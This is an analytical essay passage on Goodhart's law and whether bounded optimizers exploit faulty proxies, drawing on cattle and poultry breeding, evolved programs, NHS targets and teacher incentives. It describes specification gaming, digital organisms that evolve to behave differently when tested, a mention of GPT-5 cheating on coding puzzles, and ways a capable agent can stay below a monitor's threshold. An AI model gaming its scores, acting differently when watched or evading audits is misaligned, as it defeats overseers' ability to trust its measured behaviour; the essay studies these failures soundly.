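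Assuming that evolution reaches an optimum has worked well in other cases. Parker calculated how long a male dung fly should mate before leaving to look for another female. The model predicted 41 minutes, and the flies averaged about 36. Another model concerns wasps whose sons compete for mates only with males hatched in the same place. If n females lay eggs there, the simplest version predicts that a fraction (n − 1)/(2n) of the offspring will be male, which is 25 percent for two mothers and 45 percent for ten. Several species do produce a higher proportion of sons when more mothers share a site. Ibarra and colleagues (2002) grew the bacterium *E. coli* on glycerol, which it initially used inefficiently. After about 700 generations, it had reached the maximum growth rate that a model of its metabolism predicted.

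Each of these traits strongly affects reproduction, can vary in small steps and had many generations to adjust. The models also consider only a few options. Parker asked only how long a fly should mate, rather than how to design the best possible fly. Ngo's objection that nobody can describe the policy that maximizes human fitness therefore doesn't apply to these models. A perfect optimizer can be a good model of a bounded one if the set of options is small and realistic. Under the third view, the Goodhart theorems would be restated for such sets.

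### How selection changes traits outside the score

Selective breeding tests what happens when a proxy replaces the true objective, because the breeder specifies the proxy explicitly. Optimality models compare the results of natural selection with selection's own objective, so they don't test this.

Suppose a breeder selects for trait X, and the chosen parents are on average i standard deviations above the population. Let h² be heritability, the share of a trait's variation that offspring inherit in this simple model. The offspring then improve on X by i · h_X² standard deviations. A second trait, Y, changes by

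CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_Y,

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y and r_G is the genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genes affect both traits. Selection raises the genetic value of X by i · h_X genetic standard deviations. A fraction r_G of this carries over to Y, and multiplying by h_Y · σ_Y converts the result into the units of Y.

*Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* reports a genetic correlation of about 0.35 between milk yield and "days open", the time from calving to the next pregnancy. Suppose heritability is 0.3 for milk yield and 0.04 for days open, days open has a standard deviation of 60 days, and selection intensity i is 1. Selecting for milk yield then adds 0.3 standard deviations of milk yield and 2.3 days open per generation. Selecting equally strongly for longer days open would add only 2.4 days. Low heritability makes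 a trait slow to improve, but does little to stop it from worsening under selection for a correlated, more heritable trait.

The equation doesn't predict overoptimization by itself. If a cow's value is a fixed weighted sum of milk and fertility, and the genetic terms stay constant, value either rises every generation or falls every generation. It can rise and then fall only if something changes, such as the cost of each further day without a pregnancy. In practice, selection also alters the genetic terms, so the equation is most reliable over a few generations.

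### Dairy cattle bred for milk

American breeders ran something close to this experiment on Holstein cows. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that annual milk yield rose 79 percent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Cows in 2004 also took about 30 days longer to conceive.

The best evidence that selection caused the decline comes from the University of Minnesota, which has bred a line of Holsteins without selection since 1964. A second line, selected for milk, was managed the same way. Its milk yield rose and its fertility fell in step with the national averages, while neither changed in the unselected line. Ma and colleagues also found 198 genes with known roles in fertility in or near the parts of the genome that selection had altered.

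The cause is still somewhat disputed. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* found correlations close to zero between milk yield and fertility in its sample, and suggests that good feeding and management may explain the difference from earlier studies. It notes a debate over whether fertility fell because of selection for milk or because nobody was selecting for fertility. The Minnesota lines count against the second explanation, since nobody selected the stable line for fertility either.

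Breeders responded by changing the proxy. Cows' pregnancy rate declined from 1960 to 2000, according to *Impact on U.S. Dairy*, by the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which calculates American cows' genetic ratings. The decline slowed after 1994, when breeders could also select for how long cows stay productive, and began to reverse in the early 2000s, when they could select for pregnancy rate directly. *Identification of Loci and Pathways Associated with Heifer Conception Rate* reports that conception in young cows that had not yet calved fell from about 60 percent in 1950 to 52 percent in the early 2000s, then rose by 6 percentage points after breeders added it to their selection indexes in 2014. Genetics doesn't account for all of the improvement in fertility; *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* (Consentini, Wiltbank and Sartori, 2021) also emphasizes nutrition,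 housing and hormone programmes that time insemination.

The new measure, introduced in 2003, was also flawed because it assumed that every herd starts breeding cows 50 days after calving. Many farmers now wait longer, and a herd that starts at day 80 adds about 30 days open without any change in its cows. The original model counted part of this added delay as genetic. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025) still showed pregnancy rate falling by 0.21 percentage points between Holsteins born in 2015 and those born in 2020, while milk rose by 752 pounds.

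In August 2026 the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding began using an estimated waiting period for each herd. Its *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) explains that the genetic trend, which had looked flat or downward, now points upward. The correction weakens any claim that fertility genes kept deteriorating in recent decades. It does little to explain the difference between the Minnesota lines, because they shared the same management.

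The revision also changed how bulls ranked for pregnancy rate. In the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026), the correlation between old and new rankings was only 0.74 to 0.83, depending on the group of bulls. Rankings on overall merit hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99, because pregnancy rate makes up only about 2 percent of the main index. The same document describes a bias in the ratings of young bulls. A bull's most fertile daughters calve first, so his early ratings were too high and then drifted down. The council now waits until daughters would be about 36 months old before counting their records.

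Farmers wanted milk, so lower fertility was a side effect of a programme that largely succeeded. These figures support the claim that selection on a proxy damages traits the proxy omits. None of them shows that the total value of a cow fell, so they don't support the stronger claim that the damage eventually outweighs the gain.

### Muir's hens

A better-known breeding story seems to show the stronger effect. In the version that opens Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), the geneticist William Muir kept hens in cages of nine and bred from the best layer in each cage. Within a few generations the birds were hyper-aggressive, six of the nine hens in one cage were dead, and egg production had collapsed. In a parallel line, he bred from all the hens in the best cages, and production rose by 160 percent. Purdue Alumnus, a university magazine, credits a 2015 TED talk by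 Margaret Heffernan with spreading the story to business audiences as a warning against rewarding "superchickens".

In the published experiment, described in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), Muir housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. He compared these hens with an unselected line kept in single cages, where mortality was 9.1 percent. The paper's summary doesn't mention a line bred from the best hen in each cage. In the interview, Muir says that egg producers couldn't measure individual hens in group cages because nobody could tell which bird had laid which egg.

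He explains there that the industry had moved its test birds into single cages to get individual records. Farms still kept hens in groups, so breeders were selecting in one environment for performance in another. When he demonstrated the result using a poultry company's birds, kept in full light with untrimmed beaks, the company was outraged. A hen alone in a cage has no other hens to bully, so selecting for eggs there fails to penalize aggression but doesn't directly reward it, contrary to the popular story. This is closer to goal misgeneralization than to an optimizer finding an exploit.

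The proxy, a hen's own egg count, leaves out her effect on her cage-mates. If a hen lays 20 more eggs than average but causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 5 fewer, she raises her own score by 20 and lowers the cage's total by 20. Her effect on others matters more in larger groups.

Experiments on Japanese quail provide a controlled comparison, which the hen story lacks. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines that researchers selected for body weight while limiting access to food. They selected one line only on each bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and the other also on its effect on its cage-mates' weight. After 23 rounds of selection, the second line had gained about half a gram per round, while the first had gained nothing and its mortality had risen. In the first line, the birds' genetic effects on their own weight had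 improved, but their effects on their cage-mates' weight had worsened, and the two changes cancelled out.

Housing birds with their relatives can correct part of the error without changing the strength of selection. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) found that weight responded to selection ten times as strongly when birds lived with relatives as when they lived in random groups. Mortality was 6.6 percent with relatives and 8.5 percent in random groups. An aggressive bird housed with relatives harms birds that carry many of the same genes, so its family's records reflect more of the damage.

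Aarssen (2008), in *Group-Selection for ‘Goodness’?*, doubts that Muir's hens became cooperative and suggests that selection instead favoured submissive birds that live on what a few dominant ones leave behind. Either way, the cage total was a better proxy for farm production than an individual count. But group selection had limits too. Muir recalls that one pig-breeding company did very well with it, but new owners dropped the lines because the peaceful pigs "got the crap beat out of them" when mixed with others.

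### Simple evolutionary search and faulty scores

Researchers also breed computer programs and simulated creatures. They copy the candidates that score highest, make random changes to the copies and repeat. Lehman and colleagues compare this to animal breeding, and their collection includes many cases in which the score was faulty:

- Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.
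- GenProg, a system that repairs software, had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.
- In another GenProg experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers. The scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and to all the others.
- Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a ship. It applied a force so large that the simulator's number overflowed and sometimes registered as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentleness.

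None of these searches planned ahead or came close to examining every possibility. They found exploits because the exploits were easy to reach. For example, evolving a tall body that falls over is simpler than evolving the coordinated limbs needed to walk. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. Early stopping would not have helped in such a case, because the exploit appeared before the intended solution.

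One example resembles a model that recognizes when it is being tested. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms soon evolved to stop reproducing when they met the test inputs. He then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, and the organisms evolved to perform speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates in the normal environment.

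These cases prove that weak search can be enough, but we can't use them to estimate how often it is, because Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. Fixing the score often worked, but not always. GenProg eventually produced properly repaired programs once researchers had closed the loopholes. A group of physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon first got all the atoms in the same place. They corrected their model, got another impossible result and gave up.

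### Human drives and contraception

People who worry about AI often cite human evolution as a case in which a bounded optimizer produced agents with the wrong goals. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced drives such as hunger, sexual desire and love of children, which for most of human history usually led to reproduction. Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. Very few men donate to as many sperm banks as possible, though a man who cared only about his number of descendants would.

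On this reading, people diverged from what selection had favoured because their drives were imperfect proxies and they became able to satisfy those drives without the usual results. Selection didn't have to come near a maximum for this to happen. But the divergence came from new technology, which gave people options that their ancestors lacked, rather than from more selection. "Reproductive success" is also a true objective only by analogy, because evolution has no designer who wanted it. Unlike a farmer whose cows fail to conceive, people who use contraception generally get what they want.

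Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities after which existing safety methods stop working. Pope argues that evolution shapes behaviour only indirectly, through genes that build a brain, which then learns for itself. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes a single small adjustment. AI developers, by contrast, directly update the network whose behaviour they want to change.

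He adds that ancestral and modern humans are "different 'training runs'". Each generation learns afresh in its own surroundings, so differences in behaviour between ancestral and modern humans don't show how one trained system would generalize to new conditions.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to his further claim that evolution is therefore irrelevant to forecasts about AI. It argues that if knowing the mechanism behind a case were enough to dismiss it, we would have to dismiss most historical comparisons. The objection is fair, but anyone who uses the comparison still has to identify a mechanism that both cases share.

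A narrower version of the analogy concerns learning within a lifetime. Genes partly determine what a brain finds rewarding, and each person learns from those rewards. Modern people have much the same rewards as their ancestors, but they learn in a world with contraception, and they find ways to get the reward without the reproduction that used to follow. This is a case of a flawed reward and a capable learner, so it doesn't matter that each lifetime is a separate training run. It also doesn't require anyone to be a perfect optimizer of pleasure. The comparison is weakest on how quickly a flawed reward can be corrected. The contraceptive pill has existed for only two or three human generations, so selection has had very little time to change the rewards, while an AI developer who notices a flaw can change the reward before the next training run.

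## Evidence from human organizations

People rarely search for the best possible option. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that they instead set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which he called *satisficing*. Someone selling a house, for instance, might accept the first offer above a chosen price, and lower that price if no such offer comes. Simon argued that firms behave this way too, because nobody has the information or the time to compare every alternative.

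Satisficing protects against exploits only while the standard is easy to meet honestly. Suppose a hospital can reach a waiting-time target in 20 honest ways or by falsifying its records, and its managers consider these options in random order and choose the first one that meets the target. They will falsify the records about 5 percent of the time. If a tougher target leaves only one honest way, the figure rises to 50 percent, and if it leaves none, to 100 percent. Real managers don't consider options in random order, and falsifying a record may occur to them first because it takes the least work.

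Stopping at a target can also be a sign of careful optimization. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe a "ratchet effect" in Soviet factories, where planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. Managers who expected to keep their jobs therefore beat the target only slightly. They were protecting their scores in later years, although they would have looked like satisficers to anyone who saw only one year's figures.

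### A theorem about two tasks

Economists more often assume that people maximize. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used that assumption to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward part of the work.

One of their examples is a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and reasoning, which they don't. The teacher's pay is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. The burden on the teacher depends only on total effort. Teachers also enjoy some work for its own sake, so they will put in a certain amount without a bonus and divide it as the school asks. Under Proposition 1, the best linear contract sets α to zero if the work is worthless without effort on the unmeasured task. This holds even if the tests measure basic skills without error and the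 teacher doesn't mind risk.

Let b and r be the hours a teacher spends on basic skills and reasoning. Suppose the value to the school is 2√(b·r) and the cost to the teacher is (b + r − 10)²/2, so the teacher will happily work ten hours. With a fixed wage, the school asks for five hours of each and gets a value of 10. If it adds a bonus of 0.1 for each hour's worth of basic skills, the teacher works 10.1 hours, all on basic skills, and the value to the school falls to zero. Any bonus, however small, has the same effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot drives omitted attributes to their lower bounds for much the same reason.

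This sudden collapse depends on exact maximization. With a bonus of 0.1, the teacher gains only about 0.5 by abandoning reasoning. A teacher who satisfices by ignoring gains smaller than 1 would keep the even split until the bonus reached about 0.2 and then abandon reasoning completely, so satisficing only delays the harm in this example.

The result also depends on how the two tasks interact. Suppose instead that the teacher's cost is ½b² + ½r² + ½br, minus a fixed amount of satisfaction for each hour of either task. As long as the teacher does some of both, raising the bonus by 1 adds 1.33 hours of basic skills and removes 0.67 hours of reasoning. If an hour of each is equally valuable, a moderate bonus helps. If an hour of reasoning is worth more than twice as much, any bonus does harm. If the tasks support each other, so that the ½br term becomes −½br, the same increase adds 0.67 hours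 of reasoning instead of removing them. In this theory, a bonus can therefore help or harm, depending on a relationship between tasks that an employer may not know in advance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that firms behave as the model predicts. Electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff where individual sales are hard to measure, and to use independent agents elsewhere. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. But firms have other reasons to pay fixed wages, and this evidence is about the contracts employers choose. Studies of targets and bonuses test more directly whether employees respond to a proxy as the theorem predicts.

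### Targets in English health care

From 2001 the government gave each organization in the English National Health Service (NHS) an annual star rating based on about 50 measures, of which a few "key targets" mattered most. Managers of poorly rated organizations risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood compared the reported improvements with the findings of inspectors, auditors and doctors' surveys.

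| Target | Reported result | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | The worst services rose from about 40% to nearly 70% | A third of services had "corrected" response times to under 8 minutes |
| Patients spend less than 4 hours in emergency departments | The share staying longer fell from 23% to 5.3% | Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, or drafted in extra staff while performance was being measured |
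| No patient waits over 12 months for planned admission | Almost none did in England, compared with 10 to 22% in the rest of the UK | Auditors found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 hospital organizations |

Records from some ambulance services showed a spike of responses at just under eight minutes and suspiciously few just over. Changing recorded times is an exploit that takes almost no search to find. Suppose a service reaches 72 percent of emergencies within eight minutes and another 6 percent between eight and nine. Relabelling half of the near misses raises its score to 75 percent, which is enough to hit the target. There were subtler methods too. The share of calls that services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, and some services allegedly moved their depots from the countryside into towns.

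Some of the improvement was probably real. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, while only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey said they had. But the survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier. Bevan (2009) argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that targets had brought real improvements in care.

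The clearest damage was to work that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The theorem about two tasks would predict this, and the managers didn't need to be close to perfect optimizers for it to happen. But nobody systematically audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood could not say whether the harm across the whole service outweighed the gains.

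Health officials, like cattle breeders, eventually revised the proxy. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a redesign based on patients' needs, which stopped the clock when the right vehicle arrived. The old system had no target for patients with less urgent conditions, who sometimes waited several hours.

### Teachers who changed the answers

Teachers can raise their pupils' test scores by altering the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for this in Chicago's public schools with an algorithm that combined unexpected jumps and falls in a class's scores with suspicious patterns of answers within the class. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators happened in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary school classrooms each year.

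Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Every teacher already knows how to change an answer, and if difficulty in finding the exploit had been the main limit, a slightly larger reward should have made little difference. Jacob and Levitt warn particularly about "bright line" rules, under which a small difference in score has large consequences. With such a rule, a satisficer has a strong reason to cheat if it is just below the line but none if it is just above.

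### Two experiments with teachers' pay

Randomized trials in India and Kenya tested the effect of paying teachers more for better test results. The Indian trial covered 500 schools and about 55,000 students, according to Marginal Revolution's blog post *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009). Some schools offered individual bonuses and others group bonuses. Two further groups received extra money or an extra teacher without conditions, and a control group received nothing.

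*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports that after two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than those in the control schools. If scores are normally distributed, the gain in mathematics would lift an average student to about the 61st percentile. The average bonus was only 3 percent of annual pay.

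Two of Muralidharan and Sundararaman's checks are particularly relevant to Goodhart's law. Students improved on questions that tested understanding as well as on mechanical ones, and they also improved in subjects that earned no bonus. The research network J-PAL reports that teachers didn't attend more often but put more effort into teaching when they were present. That fits the version of the two-task model in which the tasks support each other, since a teacher who works harder in mathematics lessons may also teach other subjects better. PDEL's *Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary from a policy research centre in San Diego, reports no evidence of gaming.

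The Kenyan trial turned out differently. It split 100 rural schools evenly between a bonus programme and a control group, as Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer describe in *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (2012). Their main study, *Teacher Incentives* (2010), reports that scores rose on the exams linked to the bonus but not on unrelated exams. Teachers did not attend more, set more homework or change how they taught, but exam preparation outside normal lessons increased. By J-PAL's figures, schools in the programme became 4.2 percentage points more likely to offer it in the first year and 7.4 points in the second. The score gains disappeared after the programme ended.

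To discourage teachers from keeping weak students away from the exam, the designers assigned a low score to any student who missed it. More students then took the exam, and the dropout rate stayed the same. Teachers could still raise scores by having students cram.

Neither trial found overoptimization. The Kenyan students gained little lasting knowledge, but the researchers detected no loss. It isn't clear why the results differed. The Indian bonuses rewarded improvement in independently administered tests, which may have been harder to cram for, but the countries and schools also differed in many other ways. Both groups of teachers were bounded, so boundedness alone can't explain why one proxy worked and the other mostly didn't.

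### A general account of proxy failure

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell et al., 2024) argues that cases like these share a mechanism with others in biology and AI. A *regulator*, such as a government, has a goal and rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for that goal. The paper's opening example resembles the British reward for dead snakes. In Hanoi in 1902, French officials paid for rat tails. Some residents apparently cut off the tails and let the rats go, while others bred rats for the reward.

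They argue that a pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. Agents will then tend to shift towards the actions that raise the proxy with the least effort. As with the evolved programs and simulated creatures, nobody has to intend this, because random variation and selection will "sooner or later" find these actions.

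The account doesn't assume a perfect optimizer, so it is a natural candidate for a result about bounded ones, but it is much weaker than a theorem. John and colleagues say the hypothesis that greater complexity makes failure more likely still needs rigorous testing. They also accept that other forces can limit the pressure, so the account doesn't predict whether or when a given proxy will fail.

The journal published 20 commentaries with the article, and several challenged how it assigns goals. Nonacs argued that a peacock's long tail isn't a failed signal of health if the peahen's real goal is to have attractive sons. Pernu pointed out that addiction is a success for the brain's dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that proxy failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. That is reasonable, but it means researchers must specify the true objective before they look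 at the results. Otherwise they could describe almost any outcome as a failure.

Other critics noted that a proxy can fail without anyone optimizing it. The article's reply distinguished *closed* failure, which optimization causes, from *open* failure, in which the proxy was poor to begin with. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help in open cases but tends to make closed ones worse. Some of the health-care evidence could fit either kind. Hospitals' star ratings were unrelated to the quality of their adult critical care, perhaps because managers neglected critical care to chase stars, or perhaps because the ratings never measured it.

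Moldoveanu suggested that proxies fail because agents usually understand the task better than regulators do, and the authors agreed that this is likely in many cases. If so, an agent's advantage over whoever designs the proxy matters more than its distance from perfect optimization. A ward manager who is a poor optimizer may still know far more ways to shorten a waiting list than an official in London can anticipate.

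### Exploits that nobody looked for

Organizations also copy one another, so together they can find an exploit that none of them set out to find. A target in the 2000s required English family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Bevan and Hood report that in many places patients could no longer book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead, so no booked patient could wait longer than the target allowed.

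Suppose one clinic in 100 had already stopped taking advance bookings for an innocent reason, such as a shortage of receptionists. Each year, every clinic compares its waiting times with those of another clinic chosen at random, and copies that clinic's booking system if the other clinic's waits are shorter. About 28 percent of clinics have stopped advance bookings after five years, and 92 percent after eight, even though each clinic considers only one alternative a year and adopts what seems to be good practice.

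Rare accidents are also more likely to happen somewhere in a large group. If a single organization would find an exploit by chance once in 10,000 years on average, it has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it in a decade. Among 600 organizations, roughly the number that star ratings covered, the chance that at least one finds it in that time is 45 percent. The others can then copy it. The group as a whole may therefore search widely even if each organization searches very little.

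Those who refuse to game a measure can also lose out to competitors who do. John and colleagues recount that when Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy. Bevan and Hood describe a similar process in which honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game the system too. They call this a "Gresham's law" of gaming, after the principle that bad money drives out good.

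Markets partly correct bad measures. A company whose internal measures drift too far from profit will lose money and may go bankrupt, which gives senior managers a reason to fix them. But this pressure mainly protects profit. At the American bank Wells Fargo, incentives to sell more products led staff to open accounts for customers without their knowledge.

### What holds people back

Exploitation in these studies was common but far from universal. About two thirds of ambulance services showed no sign of altering their response times, and the Chicago algorithm did not flag most classrooms. Some cheating must have escaped detection, but probably not everyone cheated.

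Limited search can't explain much of this restraint, because the exploits were obvious. An American company once paid its typists for each keystroke, and they apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. Relabelling an ambulance's arrival or changing a pupil's answer is almost as easy to think of. Limited search probably matters more for elaborate schemes, such as putting trolleys in hallways and reclassifying them as beds to meet a target for admitting patients to beds.

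Many people refrain from cheating because they care about the work or think cheating is wrong. Bevan and Hood call the most scrupulous organizations "saints", such as St George's, a London hospital trust that twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and then voluntarily suspended the programme. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed-wage result also assumes that teachers will do some work without a bonus. People like this aren't trying to maximize the proxy, so their restraint is poor evidence that a bounded optimizer *of the proxy* would behave well. Similarly, GPT-5 almost never cheated on coding puzzles under a strict prompt, but not because it failed to find the exploit.

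Audits add a penalty for exploiting a measure, so they could deter even a perfect optimizer if detection were likely enough and the penalty large enough. But audits work only if the auditors want to find the problem. Soviet supervisors often knowingly accepted false figures because their own superiors judged them by the same indicators, and Bevan and Hood suspected the British government of preferring not to look for such problems.

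An audit also relies on a measure, which a capable person can learn to evade. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis of the records showed that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him if he had known about it. They note that he seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and so could have kept his numbers below the threshold. They recommend random visits and some secrecy about what inspectors will check, much as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on.
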